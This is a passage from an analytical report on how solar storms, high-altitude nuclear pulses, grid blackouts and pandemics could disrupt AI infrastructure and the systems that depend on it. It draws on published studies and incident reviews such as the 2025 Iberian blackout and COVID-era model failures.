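In Oughton and colleagues' US model, a 100-year storm would cut power to 3.5 million people, and a 250-year storm would cut power to as many as 5 million, at a cost of $1.81 billion a day. Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reported the published results in September 2026.

Five million people is about 1.5% of the US population. A weaker storm in 1989 cut power to more people than that in Quebec alone. The estimate is low mainly because the model counts only transformers that overheat. It leaves out voltage collapse, which caused the Quebec blackout, so Oughton and colleagues call their figures a lower bound.

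In another respect the figures may be too high. NERC requires utilities to check whether a transformer can take the heat if storm current might reach 75 amps per phase. This is a threshold for an engineering assessment, and Verma and colleagues, who adapted the model to Virginia, stress that it doesn't mark the point where transformers fail. Their failure estimates still build on it:

chance of failure = Φ(ln(I ÷ m) ÷ σ)

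Here I is the current per phase, m is the current at which half of all transformers would fail, σ sets how gradually the risk rises, and Φ uses the bell curve to turn the result into a probability. For a new transformer, the model picks m at random between 75 and 125 amps. With σ = 0.35, near the middle of the model's range, the 83 amps in the worked example would mean a 62% chance of failure if m is 75 amps and a 12% chance if m is 125 amps. Verma and colleagues did not calibrate these assumptions to actual transformers in Virginia.

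The Virginia results matter for AI because the state has one of the world's largest clusters of data centers. In the model, 339,000 people (about 4% of the state's population) are at risk of losing power in a 100-year storm, and 535,000 (about 6%) in a 250-year storm. But the model assigns every customer to the nearest substation, so it can't predict which data centers would lose power.

An older study by Oughton and others assumed blackouts affecting 8% to 66% of the US population and estimated losses of $6.2 billion to $41.5 billion a day. The two studies differ mostly in the kind of blackout they consider. Burned-out transformers would leave a small share of people without power for months, while a voltage collapse could affect tens of millions for hours or days.

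A grid collapse seems more likely than transformer damage. Hapgood and colleagues expect the strongest spikes to last only one to five minutes. That gives transformers little time to overheat, but it can be long enough to bring down a grid, since Quebec's collapsed in a minute and a half. They also find that the most intense currents cover a few hundred kilometers at most, so a single spike would threaten one region rather than a whole continent.

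The field strength needed to cause a collapse is harder to determine. *Effect of Geomagnetic Storms on a Power Network at Mid Latitudes* (2023) cites a simulation in which collapse began at 13 volts per kilometer. Oughton and colleagues put the highest fields of May 2024 at about 12 volts per kilometer, and those of a 100-year storm at about 25. These figures may not be directly comparable, because the storm figures are peaks at single places, while simulations of this kind often apply the same field to the whole grid.

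Microsoft Research's *Forecasting space weather risks on power grids* (2026) presents a machine learning system that could give grid operators 30 to 60 minutes' warning of where a solar storm is likely to cause damage. That could be long enough to disconnect the most exposed lines, as New Zealand's operator did in May 2024. Here AI could bring the vulnerability multiplier below 1, if operators have a plan ready and the forecasting system is still running.

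### Chips, clocks and particles

A solar storm's electric field can't do much inside a data center, because the wires there are too short. At 20 volts per kilometer, a 100-meter cable would pick up 2 volts and a 30-centimeter circuit board 0.006 volts. The storm would affect the servers through their power supply, first by distorting the current and then perhaps by causing a blackout, which backup generators can cover for a limited time.

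Solar storms also disrupt the accurate time signals from navigation satellites, which phone networks, power grids and data centers use to keep their clocks in step. Hapgood and colleagues expect a severe storm to interrupt these signals repeatedly for several days, for seconds to tens of minutes at a time. A good local clock can cover these gaps, so well-equipped data centers would probably keep running. Systems that need a continuous position fix are more vulnerable. The May 2024 storm hit US farming hard, according to *A worst-case solar storm could knock out satellites, GPS and power grids*.

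Some solar eruptions could interfere with chips directly. They send out high-energy particles that shower the ground with neutrons, and a neutron can flip a bit in a chip's memory. Hapgood and colleagues estimate that a 1-in-150-year particle storm would raise radiation at ground level in London about 200-fold for 1 to 12 hours. Error rates in unprotected electronics would rise sharply, and some high-voltage components could burn out.

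Suppose neutrons normally interrupt a large AI training job once a day (an invented figure). At 200 times that rate, they would interrupt it about every seven minutes. Meta's largest jobs can take up to 10 minutes to restart, so a developer might as well pause training until the storm passed. Inference would be easier to continue, though a flipped bit could occasionally cause a wrong answer that nobody notices. The 1859 storm left no sign of a severe particle storm in natural records such as tree rings and ice cores, so it apparently didn't bring one, and a repeat might not either.

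### Would undersea cables survive?

Abdu Jyothi (2021) warned in *Solar Superstorms* that a solar storm could cause internet outages across the globe for several months, and that undersea cables were at greater risk than cables on land. The glass fibers are safe because they carry light, but the light fades with distance, so long cables need repeaters on the seabed to boost it. A copper conductor inside the cable supplies the repeaters with about 1 amp. If a storm drove as much current through that conductor as it can through a power line, it could burn out many repeaters at once.

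Engineers at Google, which owns several cables, replied with measurements in *Solar storms and submarine internet cables* (Castellanos, Conroy and colleagues, 2022). They compared a month of voltage records from four ocean cables with nearby magnetic readings, and added one reading from the 1989 storm. The voltage rose almost in proportion to the magnetic disturbance. Extending this trend to a Carrington-size storm gives just under 1,000 volts, about the same as in the power line example above.

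The current is far smaller, though, because the cable's conductor is long and thin. At 1.3 ohms per kilometer, a 6,600-kilometer cable has a resistance of 8,580 ohms, so the storm would change the current by only about 0.11 amps. The power line carried more than 2,000 times as much. Hapgood and colleagues agree that Abdu Jyothi significantly overstated the risk by assuming that cables and power lines would carry similar currents.

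But Google's estimate of the voltage may be too low. In February 1958, a storm induced 2,650 volts in a cable between Scotland and Newfoundland, and 2,100 volts in the opposite direction seven minutes later. That is over twice what Google's trend predicts for a Carrington-size storm. Castellanos and colleagues also attribute the voltage entirely to the coasts, arguing that deep water shields the rest of the cable. *An examination of geomagnetic induction in submarine cables* (Boteler, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) finds that electric fields along the route contribute too.

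Hapgood and colleagues therefore use 3,000 volts as their worst case. One of the cables in Google's study could probably handle that, because the equipment at each end normally supplies 5,226 volts and can supply up to 12,000. If one end had failed, the other would have to supply all 10,452 volts, leaving only about 1,500 to spare. Google expects the equipment to shut down safely when it reaches its limit, so that staff can restart it after the storm. The British group still lists damaged repeaters as a possible effect. Chakraborty, Boteler and colleagues write in *An investigation of geomagnetic effects on modern submarine cables* that the risk to modern cables has not been quantified well enough.

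A solar storm now looks unlikely to cause a months-long global internet outage by burning out repeaters in undersea cables. Google's engineers conclude that the main risk to the internet is a storm's effect on power grids.

### The three parts of a nuclear pulse

A nuclear explosion above the atmosphere produces a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, or HEMP. The blast doesn't reach the ground, but the pulse can affect everything within sight of the explosion. From 400 kilometers up, the horizon is about 2,200 kilometers away, so one explosion above the middle of the United States could expose most of the country to the pulse, though its strength would vary from place to place.

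The pulse has fast, intermediate and slow parts. The figures below come from *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview* (Horton, 2019). EPRI, the Electric Power Research Institute, does research for electric utilities.

The fast part of the pulse, E1, occurs when gamma rays from the explosion knock electrons out of air molecules in the upper atmosphere. Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, which makes them give off a burst of radio energy. At the worst location on the ground, the electric field climbs to 50,000 volts per meter within 2.5 billionths of a second.

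E1 can damage electronics directly because its field is strong enough that even a power cord or network cable can pick up a damaging voltage. The field is 2.5 million times as strong as a solar storm's, which is 20 volts per kilometer, or 0.02 volts per meter. Walls weaken the pulse and a cable picks up only part of it, so the damage would vary greatly from building to building.

The intermediate part, E2, is about 100 volts per meter and resembles a nearby lightning strike. EPRI expects it to have no effect on the transmission system, which utilities already protect against lightning.

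The slow part, E3, occurs because the explosion disturbs Earth's magnetic field. It reaches tens of volts per kilometer and saturates transformers as a severe solar storm does. It lasts minutes at most, so transformers have less time to overheat than in a storm lasting days. But E1 may already have damaged the relays and controls that normally protect the transformers.

### Why experts disagree about HEMP

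The EMP Commission, which the US Congress created in 2001, warned that a single high-altitude nuclear explosion could black out much of the country for months or longer, and that many people could die as supplies of water, food and medicine failed.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) reached a milder conclusion in 2019, after a three-year study. According to Power Magazine, the study found that the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion could significantly damage grid electronics and cause a regional voltage collapse, but it did not support the idea of a nationwide blackout lasting many months or years.

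EPRI (2019) and the Commission differ partly in the pulse they assume. EPRI used scenarios from Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, while the Commission recommended in 2017 that planners prepare for an E3 field of up to 85 volts per kilometer. EPRI's study also covered only one explosion, according to EEI's *EPRI EMP Report & Grid Security*. An attacker with several weapons could hit more than one region, or strike again during repairs.

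They also differ in scope. The Commission looked at society as a whole, including how one failed system disables another, while EPRI studied only the transmission system. In EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*, Horton warns readers not to conclude that the institute has solved the problem, because a pulse "would hit everything". If power plants, pipelines and phone networks failed too, an intact transmission system might have little electricity to carry.

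The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force, a group of US military, government, academic and industry experts, reviewed EPRI's work in *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report* (2019). The task force commends the effort but argues that the country will not put effective protection in place if officials rely on EPRI's methods and conclusions. Both sides have incentives to favor their own positions, because utilities might have to pay for the protection and defense specialists are paid to plan for the worst.

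EPRI's estimate is the better documented one for the transmission lines and transformers it studied, because it is based on extensive laboratory tests. It did not cover data centers, so it is weak evidence about them. A data center's fiber-optic links would not pick up the pulse, and a metal building would weaken it. But copper cables, power supplies and cooling controls could all be vulnerable, and accelerators overheat within minutes if cooling stops.

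Lost accelerators would be especially hard to replace. Pilz and colleagues' database suggests that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power. If so, and if E1 destroyed a tenth of the US share (an invented figure), the world would lose 7.5% of its AI computing power, a little less than a year of wear at 9% a year. If E1 destroyed half of the US share, the loss would equal about five years of wear.

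### What each event would break, and for how long

Replacing large transformers could take longer than any other repair to the grid, because manufacturers build most of them to order. Verma and colleagues cite a 2014 US government report that put the wait at 5 to 16 months, or longer when demand is high. The wait is probably longer in 2026, because new data centers also need transformers. In Britain, replacing a transformer takes one to two months if a spare is available in the country, according to Hapgood and colleagues, but spares run out if many transformers fail at once. Storm damage can also appear months or years later, when overheated insulation wears out.

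The table combines these findings with judgments where no good estimate exists.

| Event | What it would break | How widely | How long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Storm like May 2024 | Very little, apart from interrupted satellite signals | Worldwide, but mildly | Hours to days |
| Carrington-size storm: voltage collapse | Power supply, with little lasting damage | One or more regions, perhaps tens of millions of people | Hours to days |
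| Carrington-size storm: transformer damage | Some large transformers | Scattered areas, with a few million people in the US | 1 to 2 months with a spare, often over a year without |
| Severe particle storm | Stored bits and some high-voltage components | Worst at high latitudes | 1 to 12 hours, plus repairs |
| HEMP, E1 | Unprotected electronics, possibly including servers | Up to about 2,200 km from the point below a 400-km-high explosion | Weeks to months, and possibly years for accelerators |
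| HEMP, E3 | Power supply and perhaps some transformers | A region (EPRI) or much of a country (the Commission) | Days (if damage is light) to a year or more |

If a solar storm burned out the transformer that feeds a data center, the accelerators inside might sit undamaged but idle for a year. Their owner could move the work to another site with spare capacity, or truck the machines to a place that still had power. After the E1 pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion, there might be no working machines to move, and other owners across the region would be trying to buy replacements at the same time.

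## Can the power grid and AI recover from a blackout if each needs the other?

In 2026, a power grid can probably restart without AI, because people still restart it using telephones and conventional control software. AI can't run for long without the grid, since data centers' backup fuel lasts only days. For now, a bigger problem is that the grid and the phone network need each other, which slowed recovery after Spain and Portugal lost power on April 28, 2025.

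### What AI does on the grid

Besides power and telecommunications, many data centers need cooling water from a city supply, whose pumps also run on electricity.

In the other direction, grid operators use machine learning to forecast demand, wind and sunshine, so they can keep less generation on standby. The table is a judgment about how a typical large grid divides the work in 2026.

| Task | Time available | Who or what does it |
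| --- | --- | --- |
| Disconnecting a faulty line | Under a tenth of a second | Protective relays with fixed settings |
| Holding the frequency steady | Seconds to minutes | Power plant controls and conventional software |
| Switching lines and voltage equipment | Minutes | Mostly human operators |
| Testing what would happen if a line failed | Every 5 or 10 minutes | Conventional simulation software |
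| Forecasting demand, wind and sun | Minutes to days ahead | Increasingly machine learning |
| Choosing which plants will run | Hours to a day ahead | Markets and optimization software, using those forecasts |
| Advising operators in an emergency | Minutes | Experienced colleagues, with AI advisers on trial in some places |

Few grid operators publish a list of their tools. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) notes that public reports on the blackout don't document which tools the Spanish control room had. The reports do show that people still did a lot by hand, including more than 100 switching actions that morning. Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review, so its criticism of the grid operator warrants some caution, but the list of actions comes from the official inquiry.

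### How data centers disturb the grid

Data centers can also destabilize the grid that supplies them. At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a device that protects against lightning failed on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia. Automatic equipment disconnected the line and, because many faults clear on their own, tried several times to reconnect it. This fault didn't clear, and the area had six voltage dips in 82 seconds, according to NERC's *Incident Review*. Each dip lasted less than 0.07 seconds and cut the voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal.

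When the grid's voltage dips, a data center's batteries take over instantly, and most systems return to grid power moments later. But control equipment at many sites counts the dips and, after a set number, typically three in a minute, moves the site to backup power until someone reconnects it to the grid by hand. In Virginia, the first three dips came within 16 seconds. About 1,500 megawatts (MW) of data center demand left the grid, and 1,260 MW of it stayed off for hours.

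Grid planners have long prepared for the sudden loss of a power plant, but much less for the sudden loss of customers. When demand disappears, generators briefly produce more power than customers are using, so they speed up and the frequency rises. Power Magazine points out that generators already running at their minimum can't reduce output any further. Voltage rises too, because the lines are carrying less power. If frequency or voltage goes too high, protective equipment starts disconnecting power plants, and the surplus can become a shortage. In 2024 the frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz, harmlessly above the standard 60, but operators had to bring down voltages that had reached 7% above nominal.

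A larger event followed on July 22, 2026, in the same part of Virginia. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, reports that 2,970 MW of data centers switched to backup power after another line failure. This raised the voltage, causing a small cascade as another 1,099 MW of data centers disconnected. Total demand on PJM's grid fell 3.8%, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW. Operators restored the balance within nine minutes, well under the 30 that NERC allows.

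NERC has so far relied mostly on advice. It found that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for data centers, and in May 2026 it issued an alert, *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), with seven recommended actions. These include obtaining data centers' protection settings, recording how the sites behave in a disturbance and setting up direct communication with them. Companies had to report their progress by August 3 but face no penalty for ignoring the advice. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) adds that the demand of some large sites also oscillates within seconds, which leaves operators little time to react.

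On July 16, six days before the larger event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to submit a first set of binding rules by the end of 2026. The draft covers sites of 50 MW or more on lines of at least 100 kilovolts (Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM sent FERC separate proposals in November (Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). But the first set won't include a ride-through requirement, which specifies the voltage dips a data center must withstand without disconnecting. PJM expects that requirement in 2027. Texas already approved its own ride-through rules in July (DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers*).

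### How to restart a dead grid

Most power plants can't start without outside electricity to run their pumps, fans and controls. Restarting a grid without outside power is called a black start, and it relies on a few plants that can start on their own. These are often hydroelectric dams, or gas turbines with diesel generators.

Control room staff first find out what has failed. They open switches across the dead network so that the first plant doesn't have to supply a whole city at once. Then they phone a self-starting plant, whose staff start it and energize a line toward a larger plant. This step can fail because a long line with no customers on it can push the voltage too high and disconnect itself.

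The larger plant uses the power to start its own pumps. Operators then connect customers in small blocks, matching each block with more generation. The result is an island, a small working grid separate from everything else. Islands are fragile, as a standard formula shows:

initial fall in frequency, in hertz per second = f × ΔP ÷ (2 × H × S)

Here f is the normal frequency, ΔP is the demand just added and S is the capacity of the running generators. H is the energy stored in their spinning parts, expressed as seconds of full output. If f is 50 hertz, H is 4 seconds and operators connect a 10-MW district to an island with 200 MW of generators, the frequency starts falling at 50 × 10 ÷ (2 × 4 × 200) ≈ 0.31 hertz per second. The generators have about three seconds to respond before the frequency has dropped by 1 hertz, which is roughly where emergency disconnections begin in Europe. On a 30,000-MW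 grid, the same district would cause a fall of only 0.002 hertz per second. If a 100-MW data center reconnected to the small island all at once, the frequency would drop by 1 hertz in about a third of a second.

The size of a block is also hard to know. After hours without power, refrigerators and heaters all switch on together, so a district can draw far more than usual. Rooftop solar panels then reconnect and reduce demand.

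To join two islands, operators adjust one until its frequency and voltage match the other's and the two alternating currents are in step. A device at the substation checks the match before the switch closes. The joined islands can take larger blocks of load, and operators gradually reconnect everyone else.

| Step | Telecommunications | Software | AI forecasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find the damage and open switches | Essential | Needed for remote control, though crews can switch by hand | Not needed |
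| Start the first plant | A phone call | The plant's own controls | Not needed |
| Energize lines | Essential | Helps predict the voltage | Not needed |
| Build islands | Constant contact | Helps track supply and demand | Help with sizing blocks and predicting solar output |
| Join islands | Contact between both sides | A local device can check the match | Not needed |
| Reconnect everyone else | Essential | Essential at normal speed | Useful, especially with much wind and solar power |

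AI forecasts help mainly when the grid is already partly running. Even then, a model trained on ordinary days may not predict demand well just after a blackout.

### Spain and Portugal, April 28, 2025

Spain and Portugal had to go through these steps after a collapse that took less than 90 seconds. Their mainland grids lost all demand, 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, according to Digital Substation. ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators, set up the official inquiry. Its *28 April 2025 Blackout* attributes the collapse to a combination of oscillations, poor voltage control and power plants that disconnected.

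The voltage was rising, and generators helped hold it down by absorbing reactive power. When some disconnected to prevent damage, the voltage rose further, causing more to disconnect. Devices called shunt reactors could have absorbed the excess reactive power, but operators switched them by hand. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) found that only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected at 12:32 p.m., a minute before the blackout, and nobody could connect the rest in time. The sudden loss of data centers also raises voltage, so it could start a similar collapse in a grid with as little margin as Spain's.

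The inquiry recommends switching the reactors automatically. This needs only a conventional controller, so it would make the grid safer without making it depend on AI.

| Time | Stage of recovery |
| --- | --- |
| 12:33 p.m. | Blackout |
| 12:43 p.m. | First Spanish substation has power, from France |
| 3:30 p.m. | Eight black-start islands running in Spain |
| 6:36 p.m. | Portugal reconnects to the European grid through Spain |
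| 12:22 a.m. | Portugal's transmission grid fully restored |
| 4:00 a.m. | Spain's transmission grid fully restored |
| 7:00 a.m. | 99.95% of Spanish demand restored |

These times come from the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica (2025), Power Peak Digest, and POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Portugal's only neighbor, Spain, had also lost power, so Portugal had to start restoring its grid with two self-starting plants, while Spain could draw power from France and Morocco (ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025)). Portugal still restored power sooner, probably because its grid is much smaller.

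Some self-starting plants were hard to start, and attempts to build power islands failed in several regions, including Galicia and Andalusia, which had to wait for power from their neighbors. Solar and wind output that operators couldn't control made islands unstable. Voice links failed at local distributors and power plants, although the national grid operators' systems kept working. The panel's recommendations, which are voluntary, include realistic black-start tests every three years and at least 24 hours of backup for voice and data links that don't use public networks.

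According to heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, people considered the 16-hour recovery a masterstroke for an outage of that size. Conditions were also favorable, since the weather was mild, little equipment needed replacing and France still had power. A severe solar storm could damage transformers and black out neighboring countries too, so 16 hours is closer to a good recovery time than a typical one for a disaster.

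### How long batteries and diesel last

| Equipment | Typical backup | Enough for 16 hours? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data center batteries | Minutes, until the generators start | No, but they don't need to be |
| Phone exchanges and mobile masts | A few hours | No |
| Substation batteries, which power switches and controls | About 8 hours | Often not |
| Data center diesel | 1 to 3 days | Yes |

NERC describes the data center batteries, and the figure for phone networks comes from Ebre Digital, a regional Catalan website. The other two figures are rough typical values, and individual sites vary widely.

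Héctor Esteban González, a telecommunications professor in Valencia, explained in Science Media Centre Spain's *Why telecommunications were so vulnerable during the blackout* (2025) that a phone call needs power along its whole path, so one mast or exchange that loses power can end it. Internet traffic in Madrid fell 57% during the blackout, from 588 to 252 gigabits per second, according to Ekos Negocios. Some of the drop came from people whose home routers had no power, so a data center running on diesel would not have helped them.

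Diesel is also hard to resupply at this scale. Generators burn roughly a quarter of a liter per kilowatt-hour, so a 100-MW data center uses about 25,000 liters an hour, most of a road tanker's load. Running it for a week would take well over 100 deliveries, and hospitals and water companies would want the same fuel.

### When each system waits for the other

In computing, a deadlock occurs when two programs each wait for the other and neither can continue. A power grid and a phone network could get stuck in a similar way, because the phones need power and grid staff need phones to restore it.

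Suppose a restart takes 16 hours with working communications, and that staff work a quarter as fast without them (invented figures). If the phone batteries last 6 hours, the remaining 10 hours of work take 40, and the whole restart takes 46. Another 10 hours of battery would shorten the blackout by 30 hours. A data center with 48 hours of diesel could barely keep running until the grid came back. If staff worked a fifth as fast, the restart would take 56 hours and the data center would lose power before then.

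That would matter to the grid only if the control room needed AI running in that data center. In 2026, operators would probably lose some forecasts and carry on with cruder ones. An operator would be worse off if it had moved its control software to the cloud, or let an AI adviser replace the staff who knew how to build power islands. Operators can avoid this part of the loop by running essential software on their own computers with their own backup power.

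A true deadlock is unlikely, because people can usually find a way around it, such as satellite phones, radios or a messenger in a car. But these workarounds are slow, and the diesel for backup generators could run out first.

### A model of linked networks

The best-known mathematical analysis of this problem is *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2010), by Buldyrev and colleagues. They cite Italy's 2003 blackout, in which failed power stations disabled communications that other power stations needed.

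Their model has two networks, say of power stations and communication hubs. Each station depends on one hub, and each hub on one station. The researchers remove some stations at random, and the hubs that depend on them fail. Anything now cut off from the largest connected group in its own network also fails, which disables partners in the other network, and so on until the failures stop. For two randomly connected networks of the same kind:

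S = p(1 − e^(−kS))²

Here p is the share of stations that survive the initial damage, k is the average number of connections each station has within its own network, and S is the share still working at the end. If k is 4, removing 38% of the stations leaves about 37% working, but removing 39% leaves almost none. A single network that doesn't depend on another would still have about 54% working after losing 39%. Linked networks can therefore seem resilient until slightly more damage stops nearly all their stations from working.

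But the model leaves out much of what helps real grids withstand and recover from blackouts. Its stations have no batteries, and each relies on only one hub. It also treats any station outside the largest connected group as dead, while a real station can power an isolated part of the grid, which is how a black start works. The model doesn't include repairs, so it can show how a grid collapses but not whether it can recover.

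Korkali and colleagues (2017) tested more realistic models in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*. In most cases, connecting a grid more closely to its communications network made it safer, because the controls could use information from the network to stop a cascade. The same may be true of AI, as long as the grid can still run when the AI stops. Buldyrev's thresholds therefore give a reason to look for sudden collapse, but they don't estimate when it would happen.

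### Ukraine, December 2015

On December 23, 2015, hackers took over control systems at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened switches at dozens of substations. About 225,000 customers lost power, according to an alert from the US government's industrial cybersecurity team. The hackers also damaged the devices that let control rooms operate substations remotely. Crews drove to the substations and closed the switches by hand, restoring power within about six hours. The companies worked without full remote control for months.

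This was much easier than a black start because the national transmission grid was still running, so power was available as soon as a crew closed a switch. But it shows that a distributor can lose its control software and keep supplying electricity, if it has switches that can be worked by hand and people who know the substations.

Most substations elsewhere probably still have such switches. It is less certain that utilities have enough staff who can use them, since many have run their substations remotely for decades and have fewer people who have practiced running them on site. EPRI notes that Europe has no common requirement for operators to train on simulators and standards vary between countries. Crews also have no switch for thousands of rooftop solar systems, and Ukraine had few of these in 2015.

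The number of crews matters as much as their skill. If a utility had 600 substations and each visit took an hour and a half including the drive, 40 crews could reach them all in 22.5 hours. Ten crews would need 90 hours, and by then the batteries at most substations would be flat and many data centers would have run out of diesel. Utilities don't seem to publish how many crews they could send.

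## Does AI still work in a pandemic or another unfamiliar crisis?

A pandemic doesn't damage power lines or data centers, so AI would probably keep running. Its answers could get worse, though, because the world would no longer resemble the data it learned from, and the people who maintain it or check its work could be sick. AI systems in hospitals and shops had this problem in 2020. Newer systems adapt faster, but researchers have tested them mostly on past or simulated crises.

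### Distribution shift

A machine learning model's predictions are good only while the patterns in its training data still hold. Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on.

Suppose a supermarket has sold about 100 packs of toilet paper a day for three years, and never more than 130. On the first day of a lockdown, customers want 400, but the forecasting model has ordered only 105, which sell out by mid-morning. The store records the 105 sales but not the unmet demand, so the forecast appears to have been accurate.

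A crisis can also change what a signal means. Before 2020, fever and fast breathing in a hospital patient often pointed to a bacterial infection, but by April 2020 they often pointed to COVID-19. A model that had learned the old link could flag the wrong patients with as much confidence as before.

### Sepsis alerts in 2020

Many US hospitals use a model from the records company Epic to warn nurses of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's alerts three weeks before and three weeks after the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases. The number of patients fell 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

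The hospitals had canceled planned surgery, which explains some of the rise. If none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence alone would have raised the rate to 14% (the same 953 alerts among 6,634 patients). The rest of the rise came from sicker patients or false alarms. Wong and colleagues didn't measure the model's accuracy, so it isn't known how much each contributed.

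The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many. Every alert takes up a nurse's time, and most are wrong even in ordinary times. The model in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* caught 62% of cases and gave about six false alerts for every true one. But pausing alerts may lead to more deaths. A meta-analysis, *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, found that such systems were associated with a 19% lower risk of death, though this doesn't prove that the alerts caused the difference.

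### New models for a new disease

Researchers also rushed to build models for COVID-19 itself. By April 2020, Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues had found 66 of these models, 47 of them for diagnosis (*Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, 2020). They rated every model at high or unclear risk of bias, meaning that its reported accuracy was probably too high, and recommended none for use. One model for predicting severe disease in children was built using data from 105 patients, only eight of them severely ill. Its accuracy was reported as perfect, but it was tested on the same patients used to build it.

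The final update of the review covers 606 models, or tests of models, for predicting how patients would fare. Wynants and colleagues rated 29 of them (5%) at low risk of bias and 545 at high risk, most often because the samples were too small. A few performed adequately, including the ISARIC4C score, which predicts whether patients will get worse in hospital.

Healthcare in Europe describes a review in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that examined 62 studies of models that read chest scans for COVID-19 and found no model fit for clinical use. One model had in effect learned to tell children from adults, which can look like detecting COVID-19 because children were less likely to have it.

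These models failed for a different reason than the sepsis alerts. They were trained on too little data, or the wrong data, about the new disease. If doctors ignored them, they did no harm but also gave no help when hospitals most needed it.

### Shops and power grids

The COVID-19 pandemic made retail forecasts unreliable within days. Instacart, a grocery delivery company, uses a model to predict whether a store will have an item. In March 2020 the model's accuracy fell from 93% to 61% (Vanian, 2020, *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*). Engineers began training it on at most ten days of data instead of several weeks, and updated its predictions every hour instead of every three. By June its accuracy was back to about 85%. Using only recent data helps a model keep up with a crisis, but it also leaves less data to train on, so the model learns less about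 rare items.

The Benton Institute's *Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models* lists similar trouble in fraud detection and marketing. The clothing company Stitch Fix already had human stylists to fall back on. Its AI recommends clothes to thousands of them, and they make the final choice. *A.I. algorithms had to change when COVID-19 changed consumer behavior* (Pressman, 2020) reports that when customers stuck at home switched to leggings and yoga pants, the stylists had to judge the new tastes themselves. A company that had replaced its stylists would have had nobody to do this.

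Other forecasts held up. *Quantitative Assessment of U.S. Bulk Power Systems and Market Operations during COVID-19* (2021) finds that errors in day-ahead forecasts of electricity demand grew but stayed tolerable, and that the July 2020 forecasts seem to have been more accurate than those of July 2019. Weather still drove much of the demand, and forecasters saw actual demand every day. AI planning also helped the Chinese retailer JD.com raise its in-stock rate by 50% in February 2020, according to research cited in *Retail Analytics in the New Normal* (2023).

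### Are the systems of 2026 better?

Language models can use evidence that older systems couldn't. They can read a doctor's report of a strange illness on the first day, while a model that uses only case counts can't detect an outbreak until the counts change. *EpiGuard* (2026) uses a language model to weigh such evidence and choose among several forecasting models. In a test on past data for cyclosporiasis, an intestinal infection, it detected a rise in cases before the official outbreak notice.

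Several other tests use COVID-19, which makes them weak evidence about new diseases, because today's language models have learned from text written after 2020 that describes how the pandemic went. Hiding the later case counts from the models doesn't remove that knowledge. *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) improved short-term forecasts of an epidemic wave in France by having language models simulate how people change their contacts. *Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants* (2026) tested AI policy advisers on US data from 2020.

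The 2026 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo is a fairer test. It is caused by Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the usual Ebola virus. *Planetary Prediction Engine* (Ma, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system, run by language models, that lists each week the ten health zones (of 519) most likely to see their first cases. Over five weeks it listed 15 (83%) of the 18 zones that the virus newly reached, while an existing statistical method found roughly 13 (about 73%). With so few zones, the system's true rate could be anywhere from 61% to 94%, so the improvement may be luck. The test also used seven weeks of data for training, so it shows little about the first days of an outbreak, when a warning would be most useful.

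### Ordering agents and supply shocks

Language model agents have done worse in simulated supply shocks. In *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026) let agents run a chain of four companies supplied through a port. When a typhoon warning arrived, the agents ordered up to about four times as much extra stock as a simple benchmark that covered the expected shortage. On average, the warning raised costs in every chain the agents ran, though the increase was clear for only two of the four models. It lowered costs for the best benchmark. Even when the port closed, the agents' extra stock produced no measurable savings.

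*MANGO Arena* (2026) simulates a fire at a supplier's plant. For four of the five kinds of agent compared, the variance of the supplier's own orders was 85 to 179 times that of customer demand. Customers still got everything they ordered, and each agent played only three games with the fire. The language models were cheap ones set to reason only briefly, so stronger models may do better. Some of the variance may come from the agents rather than the fire. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) finds that agents' orders vary from run to run even when demand is identical, and that averaging several answers doesn't fix this.

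In a real crisis, overordering could create the shortage it was meant to prevent. If a hundred hospitals used the same model and each ordered four times the masks it needed after the same warning, the first to order could fill their storerooms and leave none for the rest. People hoard too, but their orders are more spread out over time.

### What AI can add in a pandemic

AI's largest advantage in a pandemic may be that it can't get sick. It can take over notes, scheduling and first questions from worried patients while staff are ill. It can also serve whichever region has the most cases that week, and give a nurse in a remote clinic some of the knowledge of a specialist who can't travel. Apparently no one has measured, during an epidemic, how much of an absent worker's job AI can do.

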